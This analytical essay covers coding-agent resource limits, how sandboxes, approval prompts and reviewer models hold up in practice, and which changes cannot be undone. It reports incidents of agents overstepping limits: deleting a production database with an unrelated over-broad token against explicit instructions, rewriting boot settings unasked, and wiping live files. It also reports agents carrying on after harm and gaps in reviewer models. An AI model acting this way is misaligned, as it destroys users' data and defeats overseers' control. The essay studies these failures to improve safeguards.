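Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran Claude Code 144 times on 111 software engineering tasks without resource limits and recorded its memory use every second. They ran all 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5.

The agent's own program used about 185 MB of memory. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, in bursts that lasted only one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, on the medical imaging library pydicom, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Measuring once per second can miss shorter peaks, so the true maximum may have been higher.

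The type of tool did not predict these bursts well, since Git commands and large test suites both run through the shell. Git commands added 13.5 MB on average, while 95% of test runs with Haiku added 518 MB or less. Past runs were not much better predictors. When the researchers repeated one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and found a different solution each time.

Agents used far less of the processor, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) similarly reports that about 90% of production sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. A server running many agents will therefore usually run out of memory before processor capacity.

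### The cost of a limit that is too high or too low

Suppose a company runs agents on a server with 128 GB of memory and wants enough memory for tasks like the one on pydicom. If it reserves 4,060 MB for each agent, the server has room for about 32. Together they use 8.4 GB on average, so more than 93% of the reserved memory goes unused.

With a limit of 400 MB, well above the average, the server has room for more than 300 agents. But the kernel kills the pydicom tests whenever they exceed that limit, and rerunning them doesn't help because they need 4 GB.

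Zheng and colleagues argue that killing a program is especially wasteful when the program is an agent. Starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total task time, or three to five minutes of a ten-minute task. The agent also loses what it has learned about the task so far, and a second attempt may take a completely different course.

How much start-up time and context a kill loses depends on the set-up. Most of the start-up time went into preparing container images that averaged 3.5 GB, and if the kernel kills only the test command, the container keeps running and doesn't need restarting. The context is at risk mainly because Claude Code ran inside the same container as its commands. *TenonAgent* keeps the conversation outside the sandbox, and in live runs it could safely discard and rebuild the sandbox after 93.4% of actions in one benchmark and after every action in another.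 If a sandbox runs out of memory, *VenusRL* (2026), a system for training agents, moves it to another machine with its memory intact and continues there. Zheng and colleagues' claim that nobody can save or move an agent's context is therefore too strong.

The waste is also avoidable, because a limit doesn't have to reserve memory. Linux allows limits that add up to more memory than the machine has. The company could give every agent a limit of 4,060 MB and count on them not to peak together. Zheng and colleagues found that peak demand occurs less than 2% of the time. If ten agents each peak 2% of the time, independently, two or more will be peaking about 1.6% of the time, or about ten seconds in every ten minutes.

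The outcome in those ten seconds depends on timing. If ten agents run on a machine with 8,000 MB of memory, their own programs use 1,850 MB and leave 6,150 MB. A burst like the one on pydicom needs another 3,875 MB, so only one fits at a time. If one burst is nearly over when the next begins, slowing the later one for a second or two avoids a kill that could waste minutes.

If both programs begin together and grow at the same rate, each gets 3,075 MB and then needs 800 MB more. Neither can finish and release its memory. Slowing them further doesn't help, and freezing one doesn't release the memory it holds. Unless the kernel can move some of their data to disk, one of them has to be killed. Slowing down also doesn't help a single program that needs more than its own limit, or one with a bug that makes it request memory forever.

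### How AgentCgroup slows programs down

AgentCgroup, which Zheng and colleagues built after these measurements, gives every shell command its own cgroup inside the agent's. A small wrapper around the shell creates the group when a command starts, records the command's peak memory use and removes the group when the command ends. A large test suite can have a different limit from a Git command, and neither limit applies to the agent's own program.

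If memory runs short, AgentCgroup uses eBPF programs in the kernel to delay the less important commands. If this isn't enough, it freezes them, and it kills only as a last resort.

The researchers put this logic in the kernel because an outside monitor needs tens of milliseconds to react, and they argue that a burst may be over by then. This is hard to reconcile with their measurements, in which bursts lasted one or two seconds. At the fastest growth they recorded, 3 GB per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds would let memory use grow by 150 MB, which a server could keep in reserve.

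The agent can also declare, before running a command, whether the command needs a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper sets `memory.high` accordingly. If the kernel kills the command or delays it for too long, the wrapper adds a plain-language message to the error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to do less at once. An agent that failed to run a whole test suite could then run one file at a time. The idea is promising because an ordinary program can't adapt like this.

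However, the researchers haven't tested this part. They replayed recorded memory use from three sessions at 50 times the original speed, with no model running. The high-priority session peaked at 421 MB. The two low-priority sessions were copies of a single recording that peaked at 406 MB. Each session had its own cgroup, but individual commands did not.

In the first test, the three sessions needed about 1,233 MB of memory in total but had 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of them. With AgentCgroup, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, 95% of the high-priority session's memory requests finished within 50 milliseconds with AgentCgroup, compared with 71 milliseconds without it.

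The difference between 66% and 100% is a single process. The low-priority sessions had a `memory.high` limit of 400 MB, which their peak exceeded by only 6 MB, so they never had to work with much less memory than they needed. The test ran at 50 times normal speed, which shortens a one-second burst to 20 milliseconds, so it is unclear whether the delays would work as well in real time. It also required a Linux kernel with experimental changes that kernel developers were still reviewing. The test shows that brief delays can get several programs through a small, temporary shortage, which is useful but much less than the full design is meant to achieve.

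### How AgentCgroup did in other teams' tests

*TenonAgent* reports a much harder test, which replayed about 72 agent tasks, all submitted within ten seconds, on a virtual machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. The reported times include restarts of tasks that ran out of memory or time. AgentCgroup prevented crashes by slowing programs down, but the batch of scientific tasks took 293.4 minutes. With no special control, many tasks crashed and had to start again, yet the batch took only 43.4 minutes, almost seven times as fast. TenonAgent itself needed 7.9 minutes.

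The delays came from a fixed `memory.high` limit of 400 MB for tasks the researchers had classed as light. When such a task loaded a large dataset, it needed more than 400 MB to continue properly. The kernel kept clearing data from memory moments before the program needed it again, a condition called thrashing. *TenonAgent* describes this as swapping, but its developers had turned swap off, so the kernel was presumably dropping and rereading files. Raising the limit ended the thrashing, but the crashes returned.

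TenonAgent tested a version of its rival, AgentCgroup, that classified tasks in advance, whereas AgentCgroup's own design lets the agent declare what each command needs. But the fixed limit is the same one that Zheng and colleagues used in their replay, where the programs hardly exceeded it.

Li and colleagues also compared their own system with AgentCgroup. Their version of AgentCgroup set a memory allowance for each command but couldn't give each command its own cgroup. It imitated the agent's response to feedback by raising the allowance after 30 seconds of delays. Depending on the workload, 52 to 84% of commands took at most 10% longer than on an uncrowded machine. That result was about as good as accepting new agents until the machine was full and not controlling them afterwards.

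Besides wasting time, slowing a command can make it return a wrong number that looks fine, whereas killing it returns an error. Agents that optimise programs measure how fast each version runs, and they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the program or from a crowded machine. Li and colleagues used a benchmark to rescore the same finished programs under different conditions. On a machine that accepted agents freely, scores differed from those on an uncrowded machine by 77% on average, and the difference varied enormously between tasks.

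TideSand avoids much of this by delaying a command before it starts, when it doesn't yet occupy memory. A proxy between the agent and the model withholds the model's reply until the machine has enough free capacity. To the agent, this looks like a slow model. If a command needs more than expected, TideSand may stop it, restore the sandbox to its state before the command and run it again later. This happened to at most 0.44% of commands. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour as a system that reserved each agent's full allocation. Its average scoring error was 4%.

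In the example with two bursts on an 8,000 MB machine, delaying the second command by a second or two would prevent the deadlock, but the system has to know in advance that the command is large. TideSand estimates processor use from an agent's last three demanding commands. TenonAgent predicts memory use from the planned action and what happened earlier in the task. It identified 82.9% of the actions that needed more than 1,024 MiB, and 77.3% of its warnings were correct. An agent's memory use is therefore more predictable than Zheng and colleagues suggest, though TenonAgent still missed about one large action in six.

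### The case for hard limits

A hard limit doesn't require any prediction. It works on an ordinary Linux kernel, an administrator sets only one number, and the host's safety doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Even if the agent declares a huge test suite as small or ignores every message about memory, memory use can't exceed `memory.max` for long. Any system that slows programs down also needs a hard limit, because usage can grow past `memory.high`.

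Killing a program is also easier to understand than slowing it down. A developer who sees that the kernel killed a command at 4 GB can raise the limit or split up the work. A slowed command that is still running after an hour might be thrashing, waiting for a reply or nearly finished.

For a single agent on a personal computer, a hard limit is probably enough. On a laptop with 16 GB, the owner could cap the agent's session at 8 GB, about twice the worst peak that Zheng and colleagues recorded. Other programs can still use that memory whenever the agent doesn't. AgentCgroup's separate cgroup for each command also helps here. With `memory.oom.group` set for each command, the kernel kills every process in a runaway test suite, while the harness survives and can report the error to the model.

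More effort is justified on a server where many agents share memory. The results from TideSand and TenonAgent support holding back large commands, and slowing programs down is worthwhile when their memory demands collide briefly. The slowdown should also have a time limit. If a command has made almost no progress for a minute, other agents' bursts of memory use have probably ended, and killing the command is better than letting it thrash for hours.

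The strongest reason to avoid a kill is that it can corrupt the system, even if it prevents resource starvation. If an agent is upgrading system packages as root and the kernel kills the installer halfway, some system components may be new, others old and one half-written. For such commands, the administrator should set a generous memory limit and take a snapshot first, and the harness should freeze the installer and ask the owner before anything ends it.

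## Whether sandboxes, rules and approvals hold in daily use

Asking the owner before ending an installer protects the machine only if the owner reads the question. Sandboxes and rules also stop protecting it when someone switches them off. Critics say people do this very often because they get in the way of ordinary work. Defenders blame poor defaults, which developers have begun to change.

### What 290 public reports contain

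The critics' best evidence is the collection of 290 reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, that led Zhong and colleagues to design YoloFS. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database. The reports concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

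The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone had demonstrated a way to cause harm. The other 83 were weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated effect. The researchers first labelled the causes and effects in 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and they compared its labels with their own, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. Their account of the method gives no rate of agreement, so it is hard to know how reliable the labels are for the smaller categories.

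Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwritten or damaged files, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, including 15% that affected system files. One agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the entire set of software build tools. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

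For the causes, the researchers used all 290 reports, and one report can have several:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Guardrails in the harness failed | 147 |
| – Rules for built-in tools didn't cover the shell | 77 |
| – A filter judged a command by its text | 52 |
| – A sandbox didn't fit the work | 41 |
| A fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| The user had approved everything in advance | 80 |
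| The approval prompt didn't show what the command would do | 31 |

Rules for built-in tools cover only actions the harness carries out itself, so they don't apply to shell commands, which run as separate programs.

Harnesses therefore add filters, which compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns and allow it, refuse it or ask the user. A list of forbidden commands is never complete, because many different commands can have the same effect. The text also doesn't always show what a command will do. For example, what `python cleanup.py` deletes depends on what is in the script. Tether and YoloFS avoid both problems by looking at what a command does to the files.

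Sandboxes limit what an agent can affect, but in 41 reports they were too strict, too loose or both. Some blocked test suites, builds or access to the graphics card. The harness then offers to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. Even with the sandbox on, the agent can delete any project file it can write to.

The 290 reports contain a lot of information about how safeguards fail but almost none about how often, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. If there were a million sessions, the 158 incidents would be about one in 6,300, and if there were a billion, about one in 6.3 million. Most people who lose a file probably don't report it, so the true rate is higher by an unknown factor.

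The reports are also a skewed sample. Users have no reason to complain when a sandbox quietly stops a deletion, but they do when it blocks a build. They also post more about dramatic losses than small ones, which probably raises the 40% figure for unrecoverable harm. Among cases where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, but users who never noticed couldn't have written a report. Claude Code's 97 reports don't show that it is the most dangerous harness, since it may have more users.

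### What six harnesses allow by default

Zhong and colleagues also compared the default settings of six harnesses:

| Harness | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside it | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
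| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

"With fallback" means that the harness offers to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. Only two of the six harnesses had a sandbox on by default, and both had this fallback. With default settings, users of the other four depended mainly on text filters and prompts. The table reflects early 2026, and at least Claude Code and Cursor have changed their defaults since.

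To measure how much these settings interrupt people, the researchers gave agents 112 routine tasks. Each consisted of one file operation, such as reading, copying, deleting or searching, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). A program played the user. It always agreed, and it chose "don't ask again" whenever the harness offered that. The researchers counted every point at which the agent couldn't continue without the user:

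| Configuration | Tasks completed | Interactions per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Gemini failed a quarter of very simple tasks, mostly because its built-in policy blocked paths outside the project, and it interrupted the user most often. These results support the critics, but Codex did well enough to support the defenders. With its sandbox on, it completed every task, never interrupted the user inside the project, and needed no more interactions overall than YoloFS. It made 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 for YoloFS, because it tried each command inside the sandbox first and repeated it outside if the user agreed.

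The test measures only interruptions. None of the tasks was meant to cause harm, and a simulated user who always agrees wouldn't have prevented any harm. The count leaves out YoloFS's final review of the changes because the agent doesn't have to wait for it. Real tasks are longer, need more tools and are more likely to run into a sandbox's limits.

### How closely people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. These rates alone don't prove that people approve without looking, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when they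 have something substantial to judge.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

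The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so their own files were never at risk, and people may be more careful on their own machines. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing manual approval. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a dependable safeguard.

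Developers judge themselves more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of an agent meant to save time.

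People also reasonably pay more attention to some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant root access. If they do this, the overall approval rate understates how well they protect the host, because most prompts concern less serious actions. But these are volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

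The wording of approval prompts probably matters too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line. Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used plain descriptions instead. Its 113 participants, who don't write software, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages, spending money and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

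One group decided whether to approve each action, a model reviewed the actions for another, and the third group set its own rules in advance. For each of four kinds of consequence, such as deletion, participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never". Their rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions. Based on the differences Yan reports, approving each action blocked about 60% and the model's review about 54%.

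The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved most of the unrequested actions, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 that went through.

Yan's participants refused 60% of unrequested actions, which makes them a much better safeguard than people who refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two experiments differ in too many ways to know why, but Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in ordinary language. This suggests that fewer, more readable prompts could work better than the constant stream of commands developers see now.

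### How people set their permissions

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. They may, but interrupting works only if the user notices in time, and a deletion can finish in a fraction of a second.

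Many users loosen the rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

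The pattern appears in more than one product. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command that begins with "python" outside the sandbox. They know the risks better than most people, so more warnings would probably not change much.

Approving so many actions would matter less if few of them could do lasting damage. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a session with 250 calls would contain two irreversible ones on average. If the harness required approval only for those, the user might well read both prompts.

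The 0.8% is a rough estimate because Claude classified the calls, judging each one separately, and a call often doesn't show whether a deletion is final, for example whether a backup exists. The figure is compatible with the public reports, in which 40% of cases were unrecoverable, because the 0.8% is a share of all actions and the 40% is a share of reported harm.

### Better defaults and a second model

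Defenders of confinement can accept all of this and still argue that people switch safeguards off because badly chosen defaults make the safeguards too burdensome, and that a sandbox that includes the right folders rarely interrupts work. For its own staff, OpenAI automatically adds known development folders to the sandbox and allows network access to expected addresses, so Codex needs approval only for unfamiliar addresses. The 84% and 40% reductions in interruptions that Anthropic and Cursor reported also came from sandboxes that let routine commands run without a prompt.

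A second model can review actions that leave the sandbox, in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Without a reviewing model, the other 720 would each have interrupted someone. The model approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

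Claude Code's Auto Mode works in a similar way but doesn't depend on a sandbox. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project without review. A separate classifier model checks most other actions, including shell commands. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives an error and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto Mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode.

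Cursor's reviewer, now the default for new users, can also open files, for example to read a Python script before allowing it to run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They don't say how many harmful actions it misses.

The published error rates vary widely:

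| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Auto Mode, early version | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode, 2026 study | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Paid testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86% |
| Codex's reviewer | Synthetic cases of doing more than the user asked | 9.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to accidents because the actions came from real work. But with only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. The request "Free some space" could cause the same error if the classifier identified deleting "data-old" as risky but treated the request as permission to do it.

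Deliberately ambiguous requests are harder still. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 such scenarios in which Auto Mode missed 81% of the harmful actions. Many of these were file edits, which Auto Mode doesn't send to its classifier. This is a second-hand account of a test built to be difficult, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary use, but it does show how much the result depends on which actions are reviewed. Codex has a comparable gap. OpenAI's *Auto-review* acknowledges that its reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not catch Codex deleting the wrong file inside the project.

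False alarms seem tolerable. On 10,000 real tool calls, Auto Mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Sistla and colleagues, who tested Auto Mode on recorded sessions for Tether, found that it wrongly blocked something in 9.7% of harmless sessions. The two results may well agree, because a session with 25 calls, each with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, has about a 10% chance of at least one.

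In the study with paid testers, the model blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that the model had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, at least as commands are shown to them now, but not against careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

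A better reviewer may also encourage people to let agents do more. The testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as Auto Mode did, so agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands before the advantage disappeared. Anthropic reports that teams using Auto Mode submit only about 25% more code changes for review, but the number of changes is a poor measure of risk if people also hand over more dangerous tasks.

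### What would settle the dispute

The closest available figures to a harm rate come from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious unrequested harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Auto Mode. These percentages don't apply to ordinary sessions, because the systems flag only suspicious ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect people with riskier work preferring manual approval.

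A randomised trial would remove this second problem. A developer could assign new users to manual approval, a sandbox with fallback, or a reviewing model, and then count harmful sessions in each group. The trial would have to keep counting users who switch their safeguard off, since this is one of the failures critics describe. It should also record how often each safeguard blocks harmless work, and whether damage happened inside or outside the permitted folders.

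Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one session in 10,000 causes serious damage under manual approval and another default halves that rate. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 470,000 sessions in each group. University researchers can't easily collect that many, but Anthropic analysed 500,000 Claude Code sessions for one comparison in its study of autonomy. The developers could therefore run the trial, ideally with outside researchers deciding what counts as harm before anyone sees the results.

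If users kept the sandbox on and serious harm became rare, the defenders would be right that better defaults are enough. The sandbox would also need staging or snapshots if many users still switched it off, or if most of the damage happened inside folders the agent was allowed to change.

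## Which changes cannot be undone

Staging and snapshots can compensate for a disabled sandbox, but only for damage to the disk they cover. An agent with network access can also start servers, publish software and send messages, and restoring the disk reverses none of these actions. Undo can replace prevention only for actions that the snapshot covers or that can be reversed some other way.

### What reverses each kind of change

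| Effect | What reverses it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A changed or deleted file, an installed package | A snapshot, or discarding the staged changes | Files the snapshot didn't cover |
| A faulty module or setting in the running kernel | Removing it, or restarting | Lost unsaved work, and anything the kernel wrote to disk in the meantime |
| A bad boot setting or a new kernel that doesn't start | An older kernel, a second system partition or a rescue disk | Damage to the user's own files |
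| Overwritten firmware | The manufacturer's recovery procedure, if one exists | A machine that no longer starts, if none exists |
| A new cloud server | Telling the provider to shut it down | The bill for the time it ran |
| A published software package | Withdrawing it | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| A password that reached the wrong person | Changing the password | Whatever that person has already done with it |
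| A sent message | Nothing, though a correction may help | The message |
| Data deleted together with its only backup | Nothing | The loss |

A compensating action is a new action that cancels the effect of an earlier one, such as shutting down a server or withdrawing a package. Yan acknowledges that his file snapshots can't take back a request to another company's computers, and suggests adding compensating actions in future. If an agent started a server on Amazon's cloud and a later check failed, the sandbox would restore the local files and send Amazon a request to shut down the server. This would require a defined reverse for every request the sandbox allows.

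The harness also needs good records. Suppose an agent starts a new server, points a company's web address to it and then finds that it doesn't work. The harness has to point the address back to the old server before shutting down the new one, or visitors will reach nothing in between. It can do this only if it recorded the old server's address before the change. It should also record each request before sending it. If the connection fails just after the provider starts the server, the reply never arrives, and without a record nobody would know there is a server to shut down.

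Deletion has no compensating action. A harness can request a new storage volume from a provider, but the volume will be empty unless someone kept a copy of the data.

### Kernel, boot settings and firmware

A restart clears the running kernel's state because that state is in memory, but it does not remove any wrong data that a faulty driver has already written to the disk.

With boot settings, the restart is what causes the trouble, and the tools that could repair the settings may be on the system that no longer starts. Operating systems therefore keep other ways to start:

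- Most Linux distributions keep an older kernel when they install a new one, and list both in the boot menu. Someone has to be at the machine to choose, and the menu itself has to work.
- Many Android phones have two system partitions. An update goes to the partition that isn't in use, and the phone then tries to start from it. If several attempts fail, the phone returns to the old partition.
- Windows opens a recovery environment after repeated failed starts. It can attempt a repair or return to an earlier restore point.

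These tools restore the system but not the user's documents, which on a phone are shared by both system partitions. They also react only to a failed start, so they don't help if a server starts normally with a wrong network setting, which may prevent the person who has to correct it from connecting. Netconf, a protocol for configuring routers, has an option that applies new settings but restores the old ones unless the engineer confirms the change within a time limit, ten minutes by default. An agent's changes to a remote machine could follow the same rule, as long as the agent can't confirm them itself.

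An agent with root access can also remove the means of recovery, for example by deleting old kernels to free disk space.

A disk snapshot doesn't include firmware, the software stored in the machine's own chips. An interrupted or incorrect firmware update can leave a machine unable to start, even from a rescue disk. Linux also presents some firmware settings as files, and it protects most of them from accidental deletion because some machines fail to start without them.

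In an early case from 2024, an agent broke a machine's boot process. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had written a small program that let Claude run shell commands from his laptop. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*, he says he asked it to connect to his desktop, whose network address he didn't know, and then walked away. The agent found the desktop, logged in and went on to upgrade its software, including the kernel. When the machine didn't pick up the new kernel, the agent edited the settings of GRUB, the program that shows the boot menu. Shlegeris came back after ten minutes and was "amused enough to just let it continue". According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, the agent restarted the desktop, which then failed to start.

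If the new kernel was at fault, choosing the old one from the boot menu could have solved the problem. If the agent had broken GRUB's settings, Shlegeris would have needed a rescue disk and a copy of the old settings. The setup lacked a safeguard to limit the agent's rights once it had found the desktop. An account without administrator rights would have been enough, since finding and logging into a computer doesn't require them.

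### PocketOS: a database and its backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. It kept its production database, the one its customers depend on, with the cloud provider Railway. An agent deleted the database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account while the data was still missing. As Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it happened in this order:

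1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it came across login details that didn't match.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets programs send requests to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account.
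4. The agent sent a single request to delete the volume. Railway carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume held the production data. It also held its own backups, so these disappeared too.

The most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

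Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the deleted data "apparently in full", and quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery. Earlier articles that describe the loss as permanent, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), are therefore out of date.

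Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate off-site backups of all customers' data in case of disaster. The deletion had made backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their services. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

The decisive missing safeguard was a delay before deletion. Deleting a volume through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but deleting one through the API was final, so a harness couldn't have determined from the word "delete" alone whether the operation was reversible. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so even an hour's delay would have been enough. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

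Crane writes that nobody could restrict Railway's tokens. Abdelwahab of Railway says that narrower ones existed, but that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. A token for the test environment alone would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS presumably needed the token for its production web addresses. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act but not what it can do there, so a token restricted to production might still have allowed the agent to delete the production volume.

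Written rules didn't prevent the deletion either. Crane says that instructions from both Cursor and PocketOS told the agent not to run destructive commands. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is plausible, but the model produced the explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

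### The 48,218 files

All reports of a second incident, from September 2026, go back to a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* quotes an archived copy. The details therefore rest on one developer's account, even though news sites have repeated them.

The developer had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software for analysing past stock-option prices. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went well. The last one was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror". The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to clear out the mirror first.

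The mirror was only a partial copy. It contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another folder on the same computer. These junctions led to the developer's live work. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. At that speed, a person who stopped the script after ten seconds would still have lost thousands of files.

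The script had a safeguard against following links. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says that the script checked for symbolic links, which Windows treats differently from junctions. TechRadar says instead that it protected the linked folders but not the folders inside them.

A known problem in Python, the script's language, may explain this. Holmquist (2015) reported that `os.walk`, a standard function for going through a tree of folders, entered junctions on Windows even with the option to follow links turned off, though nobody has established that the agent's script used it. Python's standard function for deleting a whole folder, `shutil.rmtree`, treats junctions as symbolic links, as Sun (2021) confirms in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*, so it removes the link and leaves the contents of the other folder alone. The agent would probably have done no harm if it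 had used `shutil.rmtree` instead of writing its own deletion code.

Nothing enforced the instruction to leave the originals alone. Windows checks permissions on the folder that a junction leads to, so if the script had run under an account without write access to the live folders, its deletions there would have failed regardless of any mistake in its code.

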